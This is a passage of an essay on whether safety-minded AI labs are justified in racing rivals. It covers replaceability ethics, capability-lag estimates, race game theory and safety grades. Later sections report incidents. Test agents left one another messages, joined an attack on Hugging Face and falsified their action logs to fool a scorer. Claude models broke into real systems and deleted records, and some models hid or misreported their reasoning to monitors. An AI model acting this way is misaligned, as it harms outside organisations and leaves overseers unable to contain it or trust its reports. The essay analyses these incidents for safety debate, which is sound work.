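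The people best informed about these numbers also have a stake in them. In Gan's model, a lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the hazard its speed adds, so a self-interested lab will race even when the total risk rises. The same problem affects individuals. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking shares in a company whose models he might have to judge unsafe to train further. Carlsmith had already acknowledged the risk of distorted incentives and said he would try to keep his finances comfortable even if the shares lost their value. That is a sensible precaution for one employee, but it does little about the incentives of a company whose investors and staff grow richer if its estimate of p × (Rr − Rc) comes out high.

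### George and the weapons laboratory

Even if impartial estimates showed that the world is safer with the lab than without it, many people think this would not settle whether the lab acts rightly. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Silk, 2023, *Should AI Development Be Stopped?*). By then, philosophers had been arguing for fifty years about whether this is a good excuse.

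The best-known case against it is in Bernard Williams's *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973). Williams imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. George's health is poor, he has small children, and his wife has to work, which strains the family. An older colleague offers to get him a fairly well-paid job in a laboratory that does research on chemical warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The colleague replies that the laboratory will exist whether or not George works there, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man without his scruples, who is likely to pursue the research with greater zeal.

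Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results, and on that view George should take the job. Williams objects that this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions rather than other people's. He connects this idea with integrity. George's opposition to chemical weapons is part of who he is, and the utilitarian asks him to set it aside because of what another chemist would do.

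Williams pairs George with Jim, a visitor to a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one himself. Williams is more willing to accept the utilitarian answer for Jim than for George, but he denies that it is obviously right. In *Against Utilitarianism*, an abridgement of the same essay, he also rejects two easy arguments that utilitarians might use to avoid concluding that George should take the job. They might say that George's example would encourage others to do weapons research, or that guilt would ruin his life. Williams replies that George is too obscure to set an example, and that on the utilitarian's own view his guilt would be irrational if taking the job did the most good.

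Jonathan Glover defended the other side in a 1975 paper, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". He too begins with a scientist who takes a job in chemical and biological weapons research and says, truthfully, that someone else would do it otherwise. Glover recognizes that this argument could excuse a great deal, even working as a hired killer, since someone else will always be willing to do that. Yet he thinks anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find the argument very hard to refute.

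Glover first separates it from the claim that one person's act makes only a small difference. In his example, a hundred hungry bandits each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit feels innocent, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that when many small contributions add up to a noticeable harm, each contributor is responsible for a share of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

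When the act would happen anyway, Glover looks for side effects. The scientist might have found useful research elsewhere, while his replacement might not have looked for any. Refusing on principle could slightly improve the moral climate of science, and would let him campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job and working slowly would require constant deception, which might spread to the rest of his life. Glover also describes spirals, in which each person who joins or leaves a practice makes others more likely to do the same. These effects will often be enough to make taking the job wrong. If they are not, Glover thinks we should accept the argument.

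Glover rejects what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's statement in his Nobel lecture that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover objects that people who live by this principle avoid doing wrong themselves, but others will probably suffer as a result. He accepts that we can admire someone who refuses to take part and still think the refusal was a mistake.

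His final conclusion is that people who accept the no-difference argument should sometimes keep quiet about it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a course summary of the paper, explains the worry that if everyone believed harmful acts were permissible when they made no difference, people would use bad versions of the argument to rationalize terrible behaviour.

### The consequentialist reply

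In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) applies Glover's side of the argument to career choice. He imagines Sophie, who could earn more as a petrochemical engineer than in any other job and would give much of the money away. Such jobs are competitive, so if she refuses, somebody else will take the job and probably produce at least as much carbon dioxide. Nobody is worse off if she accepts, and the people her donations help are better off. MacAskill thinks her case is more like Jim's than like killing one person to give five others his organs. He notes that Williams himself wrote that "the utilitarian is probably right" about Jim.

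On integrity, MacAskill grants for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, but he thinks a commitment can rest on a mistake. Someone who hates oil companies because she wants to protect the climate misreads her own values if she refuses a job that would let her protect it better. His examples are Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm he detested in order to support Karl Marx, and Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. Anyone who objects to working for a harmful organization has to explain why we admire these men. Schindler is the more persuasive example, partly because he deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than a replacement would have.

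MacAskill does not extend his argument to becoming a hit man, and he takes seriously the danger that colleagues will corrupt an idealist. The idealist might guard against this with a public pledge or a legally binding deed of gift.

80,000 Hours, the careers organization he co-founded, later became more cautious. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) apologized for presenting the argument too simply and for using it in partial defence of harmful jobs. If a person can be replaced, their true impact is smaller than it appears, but how much smaller is uncertain. An employer may find no one else, or only someone less able, who would do less harm in a harmful job. When the apparent harm is very large, even half of it is still a great deal. The article also raised a moral objection close to Williams's, that it is wrong to shoot someone even if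 a hitman is about to shoot them anyway.

### How writers on AI labs apply the two arguments

Carlsmith applies both sides of this dispute to AI companies more directly than most. He believes the technology they are building has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else might build it anyway. He therefore relies on Hinton's excuse, but he also thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company, including Anthropic, proceed given what is now known.

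Carlsmith argues that working for a company that does more harm than good could still have good consequences if the employee's own work pushes in the right direction, but he treats whether taking part is permissible as a separate question. He thinks it is permissible for at least some of the safety researchers he knows. He calls this a strong intuition and does not try to prove it, so he gives someone who shares Williams's intuition about George no reason to abandon it.

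Others disagree about how much good a careful employee could do. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post that advises against joining a frontier lab, doubts that one more researcher would improve the odds much, even one who resisted the company's incentives. A binding agreement might also stop that person from taking an important safety discovery elsewhere. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, still thought in 2024 that such a job was sometimes a good idea and sometimes a bad one, depending on the role and the company, according to Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*

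Carlsmith does not think Anthropic should shut down on its own today, but he says a time may come when it should drop out of the race and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it shares freely. He doubts that it would do so under commercial pressure. Until then, his justification for Anthropic's staying in the race depends on whether other developers would build the same systems, and how soon.

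## Whether rivals would get there anyway

If a careful lab stopped, other developers would almost certainly still build systems as capable as the ones it had planned. Competitors have soon matched every leading model of the past three years. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and by December the Chinese company DeepSeek had a freely downloadable model that scored within two points of it on a 100-point composite scale, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*.

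How much later rivals would arrive is harder to estimate. A few weeks' delay would be worth almost nothing, while a year or two would allow the extra study of existing models that Amodei wants. In the break-even condition, a longer delay lowers R0, which makes taking part harder to justify.

### The gaps in months

The leading American labs follow one another closely. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 153.7 in December 2025. Google had released a model with nearly the same score three weeks earlier, and Anthropic passed both eight weeks later. Meta matched Anthropic's model two months after that. Some gaps are longer. Anthropic took about three and a half months to match GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The scores have margins of error several points wide, so all these figures are approximate.

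Two labs can also reach a dangerous new capability at about the same time. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had ever observed. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, later compared the two models in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Mythos Preview scored 57% at turning software flaws into working attacks, against 41% for GPT-5.5, which was slightly better at hacking puzzles. If Anthropic had closed in March, much of the jump would probably still have come in April.

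The next group consists mostly of Chinese companies, which make many of the best open-weight models (models that anyone can download, modify and run). To measure their lag, a tester has to find the date when the leading models were equally good. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) adapted a method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, and assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with this probability:

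1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI estimates model ability and test difficulty from the test results, then finds when American models reached the same ability. For each day, Epoch AI calculates how far back it must go to find a leading model that was not significantly better than the best open-weight model. A stricter version requires the open-weight model to score higher. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists its separate measurements of hacking ability, the most recent from October.

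| Period or date | Measured by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter test |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
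| July 2026 | CAISI | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. On a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 90%, against 96% for GPT-5.5. But on a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44% against 78%. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so private ones are probably more reliable. The meaning of a score gap also depends on the test, because a few points near the top of an easy one can represent many months of progress. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity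 in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported one such gap in April, the 2.7% that Stanford's AI Index found between the best American and Chinese models.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at coding the visible parts of websites. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as the end of the American advantage. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* put the model at least four months behind overall and guessed six, adding that "the months are denser now" because each one brings more progress. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a later joint test by the British and American institutes, found it significantly below the newest leading models at hacking. By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) described the opposite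 concern, that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind as the United States restricts chips and its labs stop others from copying their models.

All these estimates may be too low because leading labs do not always release their best models. Taken at face value, they suggest that if one American lab stopped, the others would replace it within weeks or a few months, and that if all of them stopped, Chinese developers would need roughly four to nine months to reach today's frontier. But the estimates measure how quickly developers follow a leader, so they may not hold if the leaders stopped.

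### How a leader's work speeds up the others

Suppose a careful lab would reach some dangerous capability in 22 months and its nearest rival in 24. If the lab stops and the rival keeps its present pace, the capability arrives two months later. But if a tenth of the rival's pace comes from the lab's work, the rival will need 24 ÷ 0.9, or nearly 27 months, and the delay will be almost five months. If the fraction is a quarter, the rival will need 32 months and the delay will be ten. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real fraction for any pair of labs, but that fraction could easily matter more than the gap in the tables.

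A lab can speed up its rivals by showing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept most of the details secret, yet several other labs had their own reasoning models within months. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 after using perhaps a tenth of the computing power that o1 took, according to rough estimates in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI compares o1's effect on other labs to that of the first four-minute mile, after which more runners seriously attempted one. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique in about two weeks.

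DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model, so anyone could learn from its methods, including the companies it was trying to catch. Epoch AI points out that leading labs can learn from followers' published ideas as well as the reverse, and that the largest labs still follow the academic literature. Publication therefore gives followers less of an advantage than it seems to, but it can still speed up the field as a whole.

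Employees who change labs also take knowledge with them. Meta spent part of 2025 hiring researchers from its competitors for a new superintelligence lab. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored nearly as high on Epoch AI's index as an Anthropic model released two months earlier. Meta also has enormous computing power, so the hires explain only part of this result.

The clearest form of copying is distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly collected at least ten million exchanges, which Epoch AI estimates at perhaps 100 billion tokens (the pieces of text that models process). About four billion tokens had been enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 is somewhat distilled, and The Decoder's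 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain its weakness at hacking.

Rivals can also steal a model. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which only the top levels would stop a determined, well-funded state. They write that most observers place AI companies at level two or three.

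The leading labs' effect on rivals' funding is harder to trace. According to CAISI, Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and $65 billion by mid-July. The later figure is about 600 times its 2025 revenue. Investors would probably have paid less for a company that trails the leaders if OpenAI and Anthropic had not shown how much a leading model can earn, though no one can say how much less.

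Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Distillation might reduce the computing power a follower needs severalfold. But even a company that knows exactly what to copy still has to train the new model, which can take three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Leading labs can also keep their best models from the public, so followers can't train on those models' answers. As AI takes over more AI research, the companies with the most computing power can run more of it, so the gap may widen.

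How much a stoppage would achieve therefore depends on who stops. OpenAI and Google have their own computing power and researchers, so losing Anthropic's ideas would probably slow them only a little. The Chinese companies depend more on American models. If all the American frontier labs stopped, the Chinese companies might take considerably longer than today's lag implies to reach the next level of capability, because they would have to work out the methods themselves.

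Copying also weakens a careful lab's case for pushing ahead, because others may soon release the same capabilities without its safeguards. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. UK AISI regards the delay before open-weight models catch up with the frontier as time for defenders to prepare, and each advance at the frontier starts a new delay.

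### What a public shutdown might change

A company that closed would deprive its rivals of its ideas, but some people who want AI development to stop think the announcement of the closure would matter more. They imagine a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars saying that powerful AI could end the human race, that it does not know how to make the technology safe, and that it is shutting down because it refuses to be responsible for the outcome. Politicians have heard similar warnings for years from executives who kept selling the product. A warning from a company that gave up its whole business would be harder to dismiss. Several developers have also said they would prefer to go slower if the others did, and the closure would mean that one of them had gone first.

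Those who think a lab should shut down concede that one shutdown probably wouldn't produce good regulation or a general slowdown. They still prefer it to racing while doing some safety research on the side. They argue that if competition prevents companies from slowing down now, nobody has explained why they would be able to slow down later, when the systems are more dangerous.

One objection to a safety-conscious lab stopping is that its work would move elsewhere. Its engineers would take their knowledge to OpenAI, Google or Meta. Investors would back a competitor, customers would switch, and the computer chips would go to whoever could pay for them. The remaining labs might then go faster, with one fewer careful lab among them. Many people would also suspect that the company had run out of money and wanted a noble excuse. Only a financially healthy company near the frontier could avoid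 that suspicion, and it would have the most to lose by stopping.

Suppose the shutdown raises the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points if nobody follows, because people and money move to less careful developers, but lowers it by ten points if it leads governments to impose a common rule. The shutdown would then lower the expected risk if the chance of success were above one in six (2 ÷ 12). Someone who thinks governments are close to acting could reasonably believe the chance is that high, while someone who expects them to ignore the shutdown could just as reasonably put it at one in a hundred.

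No frontier developer has closed because it feared its own technology, so no good precedent settles the question. Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model is weak evidence, because the public did not know about it at the time and could not react.

A company could instead stop training new models and spend everything it had on safety research and on campaigning for an agreement. Its safety researchers would have less reason to leave, and they could keep studying existing models or negotiate access to newer ones. But its income would soon shrink, because customers will not pay a premium for its ageing models for long if free models catch up with the frontier in four to eight months.

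### Whether rivals are bound to race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the assumption, shared by the objection and the counterfactual premise, that rivals will race whatever anyone else does. They write mainly about states, especially the United States and China. They define a state as racing if it makes its decisions about AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else.

They begin with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind, then revise them. For one of two states, the numbers are:

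| The state's choice | Rival refrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as supporters see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, as revised | 3 | 1 |

Supporters think a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both states would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because a race raises several risks, including nuclear war, and leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a state that gets AGI first may not be able to dominate others for long if they are close behind and can copy, steal or sabotage its systems.

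After these changes, they write, racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true only of strict dominance. If its rival refrains, a state now does equally well by racing or refraining, but if its rival races, it still does better by racing. A state that could not affect its rival's choice would therefore never do worse by racing, so the case for restraint depends on the rival responding to that restraint.

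They give two reasons to expect a rival to respond to a state's choice. Racing persuades the rival that mutual restraint is hopeless and that it must race too or be dominated. And a state that holds back can still use other means to stop its rival, such as agreements with inspections, sanctions, or threats to disable a dangerous project. They warn against putting much weight on their exact numbers, but the numbers can illustrate how much influence over the rival is enough. Suppose the rival is sure to race if the state races, and will race with probability r if the state refrains. Racing is then worth 1 to the state, and refraining is worth 3 × (1 − r). Refraining is better as long as r is below two thirds, so restraint can be in a state's interest even when its rival will probably race anyway.

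They do not say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they don't think any rival is. In 2025 they saw no real race to AGI between governments, which were investing relatively little in frontier systems. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, written with Matthew Rendall, they said in 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But Epoch AI sees signs in China's most recent five-year plan that the country is moving towards a bigger effort.

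Companies differ from states in ways that mostly weaken the argument that one lab's restraint would lead others to hold back. A careful lab faces several rivals, and one that keeps going may be enough to undo the benefit. If each of four rivals independently had an even chance of following the lab's example, the chance that all four would do so is only about 6%. Besides fear, rivals have a commercial reason to race, since the best models attract customers and investors. A company also cannot impose sanctions or send inspectors, although it can lobby a government that can.

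OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each began partly in reaction to an earlier lab, which supports the claim that racing draws in new competitors. A lab that stops today cannot undo that, but it no longer gives its competitors new reasons to hurry.

Unlike rival states, American companies are subject to a government that could impose rules on them all at once. If a careful lab's restraint helps persuade that government to act, the lab doesn't need to persuade each competitor separately.

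### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, also began as a race against a less trustworthy rival. German chemists split the uranium atom in late 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that the discovery might lead to extremely powerful bombs and hinting that Germany was already working on them. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had moved to Britain, thought an Allied bomb was the only way to deter Hitler from using one. He joined the project's laboratory at Los Alamos in early 1944.

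In 1942 the German authorities decided that an atomic bomb would take too long to affect the war, and they never began a large programme to build one. The Allies did not know this for certain until November 1944, when an American intelligence team searched captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. Rotblat heard around the same time that the Germans had given up. He left Los Alamos that December, and he is usually described as the only scientist who quit the project on moral grounds.

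Everyone else carried on. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the project tested its first bomb in July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. Rotblat later recalled that many colleagues had simply wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would end the war with Japan and so save American lives. Some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He also remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in early 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

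The episode shows that a project can continue after the fear that started it has passed. By the time the evidence arrived, the project had employed more than 100,000 people, and its leaders had found other uses for the weapon. An AI company with investors, customers and thousands of employees could also keep going if it learned that its rivals were slower or more careful than it had feared. Epoch AI estimates that the current American data-centre boom is already larger than the Manhattan Project was at its peak.

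American success also helped the next rival, the Soviet Union, which would very probably have built a bomb eventually anyway. After the bombing of Hiroshima proved that the weapon worked, Stalin sped up the Soviet programme. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had been passing designs to Moscow. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki.

The parallel doesn't show that AI companies are wrong to think they have close rivals. Germany's programme was secret, whereas anyone can test the models that OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek sell or give away, and the measured gaps are short. The parallel also doesn't show that the physicists were wrong to begin, since in 1939 they had good reason to fear a German bomb and could not rule one out. Rotblat's departure is also poor evidence of what a public shutdown would do. He was one scientist among thousands, and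 he had agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his decision could not have influenced theirs.

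## Whether a careful lab stays careful while it competes

The replacement argument holds only if a careful lab would lead more safely than its rivals. That has to be true of the company as it is today, with shareholders, customers and deadlines, not just as its founders planned it. The lab also has to be safer in ways that reduce the risk of catastrophe. Protecting users' privacy better than competitors do is worthwhile, but it doesn't make a loss of human control less likely.

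### What outsiders can measure

A careful developer would test its models thoroughly before anyone used them and guard their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. It would also report incidents promptly, let outsiders inspect its work and spend heavily on safety.

Outsiders can only partly see whether a lab stays careful while it competes. Companies publish many of their test results but say little about how they protect their models' weights. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them, but he gave no figure. Incident reports can mislead, because a company that searches hard for its own failures and publishes them looks worse than one that never searches.

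The broadest recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. It collected public documents and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas the experts knew best, against a fixed standard rather than against one another, and the institute averaged their grades. An A is worth 4 points, and each step, such as from C to C+, is worth about 0.3.

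| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
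| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Developers clearly differ, but the leaders differ much less than the field as a whole. Anthropic is 0.38 points ahead of OpenAI, little more than one step. Its lead is largest in governance, but the institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead in risk assessment. Both companies received a D+ in existential safety, which covers their plans and research for controlling systems at least as capable as people.

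If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would be the most likely to replace it at the frontier, and the index gives little reason to think that either is much worse prepared for the most serious risks. The case for keeping xAI out of the lead is stronger, since the reviewers found no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team. One reviewer accused companies of "safety-washing", or presenting a product as safer than the alternatives when the differences on the largest risks are marginal.

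The grades have several weaknesses. The institute cannot verify what companies tell it, and it cannot always tell whether a company does little about safety or just discloses little. This probably lowers the grades of the Chinese developers, which tend to follow state rules rather than publish their own policies. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so part of the grade measures agreement with a policy.

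The index also gives some idea of whether companies stay careful. Between the winter 2025 edition and this one, the overall grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, and only Meta's rose. Anthropic kept its C+, but the reviewers criticized it, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, for weakening or dropping pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had durably replaced it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further than the panel's shared findings when he told the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

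### The attack on Hugging Face

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Within two months, the two companies with the highest grades both disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems.

OpenAI's case was more alarming. In early July, the company set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on a hacking test called ExploitGym, intending to keep each agent isolated from the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

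Some of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July they found a way to leave one another messages. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and some risked their own results to run experiments that others could learn from. By the afternoon of 11 July, most of the agents then using the message board had joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part in the attack overall. METR thinks they were mainly looking for clues to how the test's automated scorer worked.

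The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack was outside their assignment, but they joined it anyway. They also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, because they wrongly expected the scorer to read those records. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified entries, all of them small.

The attack did little economic damage, but the agents' behaviour worried the investigators. One of them, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it a major warning shot that might be the last. METR investigated what the agents did and why. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies, so METR's report cannot settle whether competition had made OpenAI less cautious.

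### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude

On 30 July Anthropic described three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems. In August it found a fourth, from January. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An unreleased research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. But when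 Anthropic reran that incident from various points, the model usually continued the attack.

Anthropic at first called these events closer to operational failures, because Claude's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. It later judged this account too lenient. Mythos 5 had dismissed considerable evidence that the systems were real, and in reruns it stopped only when researchers made the evidence unmistakable. Anthropic had seen no sign of misbehaviour this serious in its tests before release. In a later re-creation of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models are a real improvement but still fail often, and Anthropic is unsure how far the simulated results apply to the real world.

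Anthropic distinguishes its incidents from an attack like the one on Hugging Face because Claude kept to its assigned exercises, never tried to coordinate with other agents and never hid its actions. The lack of concealment is reassuring, but the lack of coordination is weaker evidence because each Claude was working alone. These incidents cannot show what a thousand copies would do if they could communicate.

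More disclosures followed on 9 October. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes models that exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms they should not have and bypassed restrictions on public data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. In a message to a police department, Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested that it had seen someone near the scene of a homicide. Anthropic considered these cases less severe than the earlier ones, informed each agency and briefed the White House.

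Anthropic's response to the first incidents was careful in several respects. It searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, publicly corrected its own flattering account and released the worst transcript for others to study. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a new system that blocks models that try to escape a test and alerts a person. But all of this came after the attacks, which the company's earlier precautions had neither predicted nor prevented.

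### The danger the labs have in common

METR documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that with current systems, no lab can guarantee that its agents will stay inside their test environments. Researchers told Axios that better security alone would not solve this as agents become more capable. Amodei wants every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

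If much of the danger comes from problems that nobody has solved, even a large difference in care may change the total risk only slightly. Suppose unsolved problems create a 20% risk of catastrophe whichever company leads, and a careless leader adds six percentage points while a careful one adds two. The careful company has removed two thirds of the danger within its control, but the total risk falls only from 26% to 22%.

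The case for taking part can survive this, since the break-even condition depends only on differences in risk, but the comparison with other policies changes. If a coordinated slowdown gave researchers time to remove a quarter of the shared danger, it would lower the risk by five points, more than the careful lab achieves by replacing the careless one. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much of the real danger is shared. The equal grades for existential safety and the incidents at both companies suggest that the shared part is large.

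### Pressures that narrow the difference

Competition can also push a lab to cut its own safety testing, because every week of testing delays a release. In 2025 METR said it had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models than it had for the earlier o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Even in that time, METR found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. OpenAI denied that it was compromising safety.

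A rival's schedule may not have caused that rush, but competition clearly gives companies a reason to hurry. When Google and OpenAI release equally capable models three weeks apart, as they did in late 2025, a company can lose its whole lead by testing for an extra month. Companies can also use a model internally before outside testers have finished with it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute credited OpenAI with being the only company to disclose how its outside testing and internal use were related, so the practice may be more common than the record shows.

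Investors add a different kind of pressure. In September Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern about AI was genuine but argued that it clearly came second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic has since listed its shares on Nasdaq. A listed company that postpones a model for safety reasons can expect its share price to fall at once, and employees who own shares will lose money too.

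Anthropic's argument that commercial success funds safety research and brings influence may be right, but it would also justify almost any commercial decision. Once a lab believes its success makes the world safer, it can count revenue as a contribution to safety, and its managers may stop noticing when the two conflict.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models, which set them apart from xAI. Between 2024 and 2026 all four dropped their bans and sought defence partnerships, as xAI and Mistral were already doing. Money may not have been the only motive, since someone who believes that democracies must stay ahead may think it right to arm them. Anthropic also kept its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, at considerable cost.

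The weakened pledges to pause more directly narrow the difference between careful labs and their rivals. Some of them now contain a competitor clause, which lets a lab become less careful if its rivals are less careful. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat from its pledge had undermined safety policies across the industry.

Commercial pressure does not always override safety concerns. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, cites testimony that the company's safety committee made two formal requests to delay models and met no resistance. But the group is unsure whether OpenAI's nonprofit parent supervises the business as independently as it should, partly because of the Hugging Face attack.

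### Doubts inside the companies

The best-documented complaints from lab staff in 2026 are about safety, although employees who want to ship products can also push a lab to hurry. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely.

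The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a misleading version of it. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and staff feared their leaders would put profit first.

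An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins during training, and that it may slow down or hold back even when this costs it money. The spokesperson cited the company's recent training delay.

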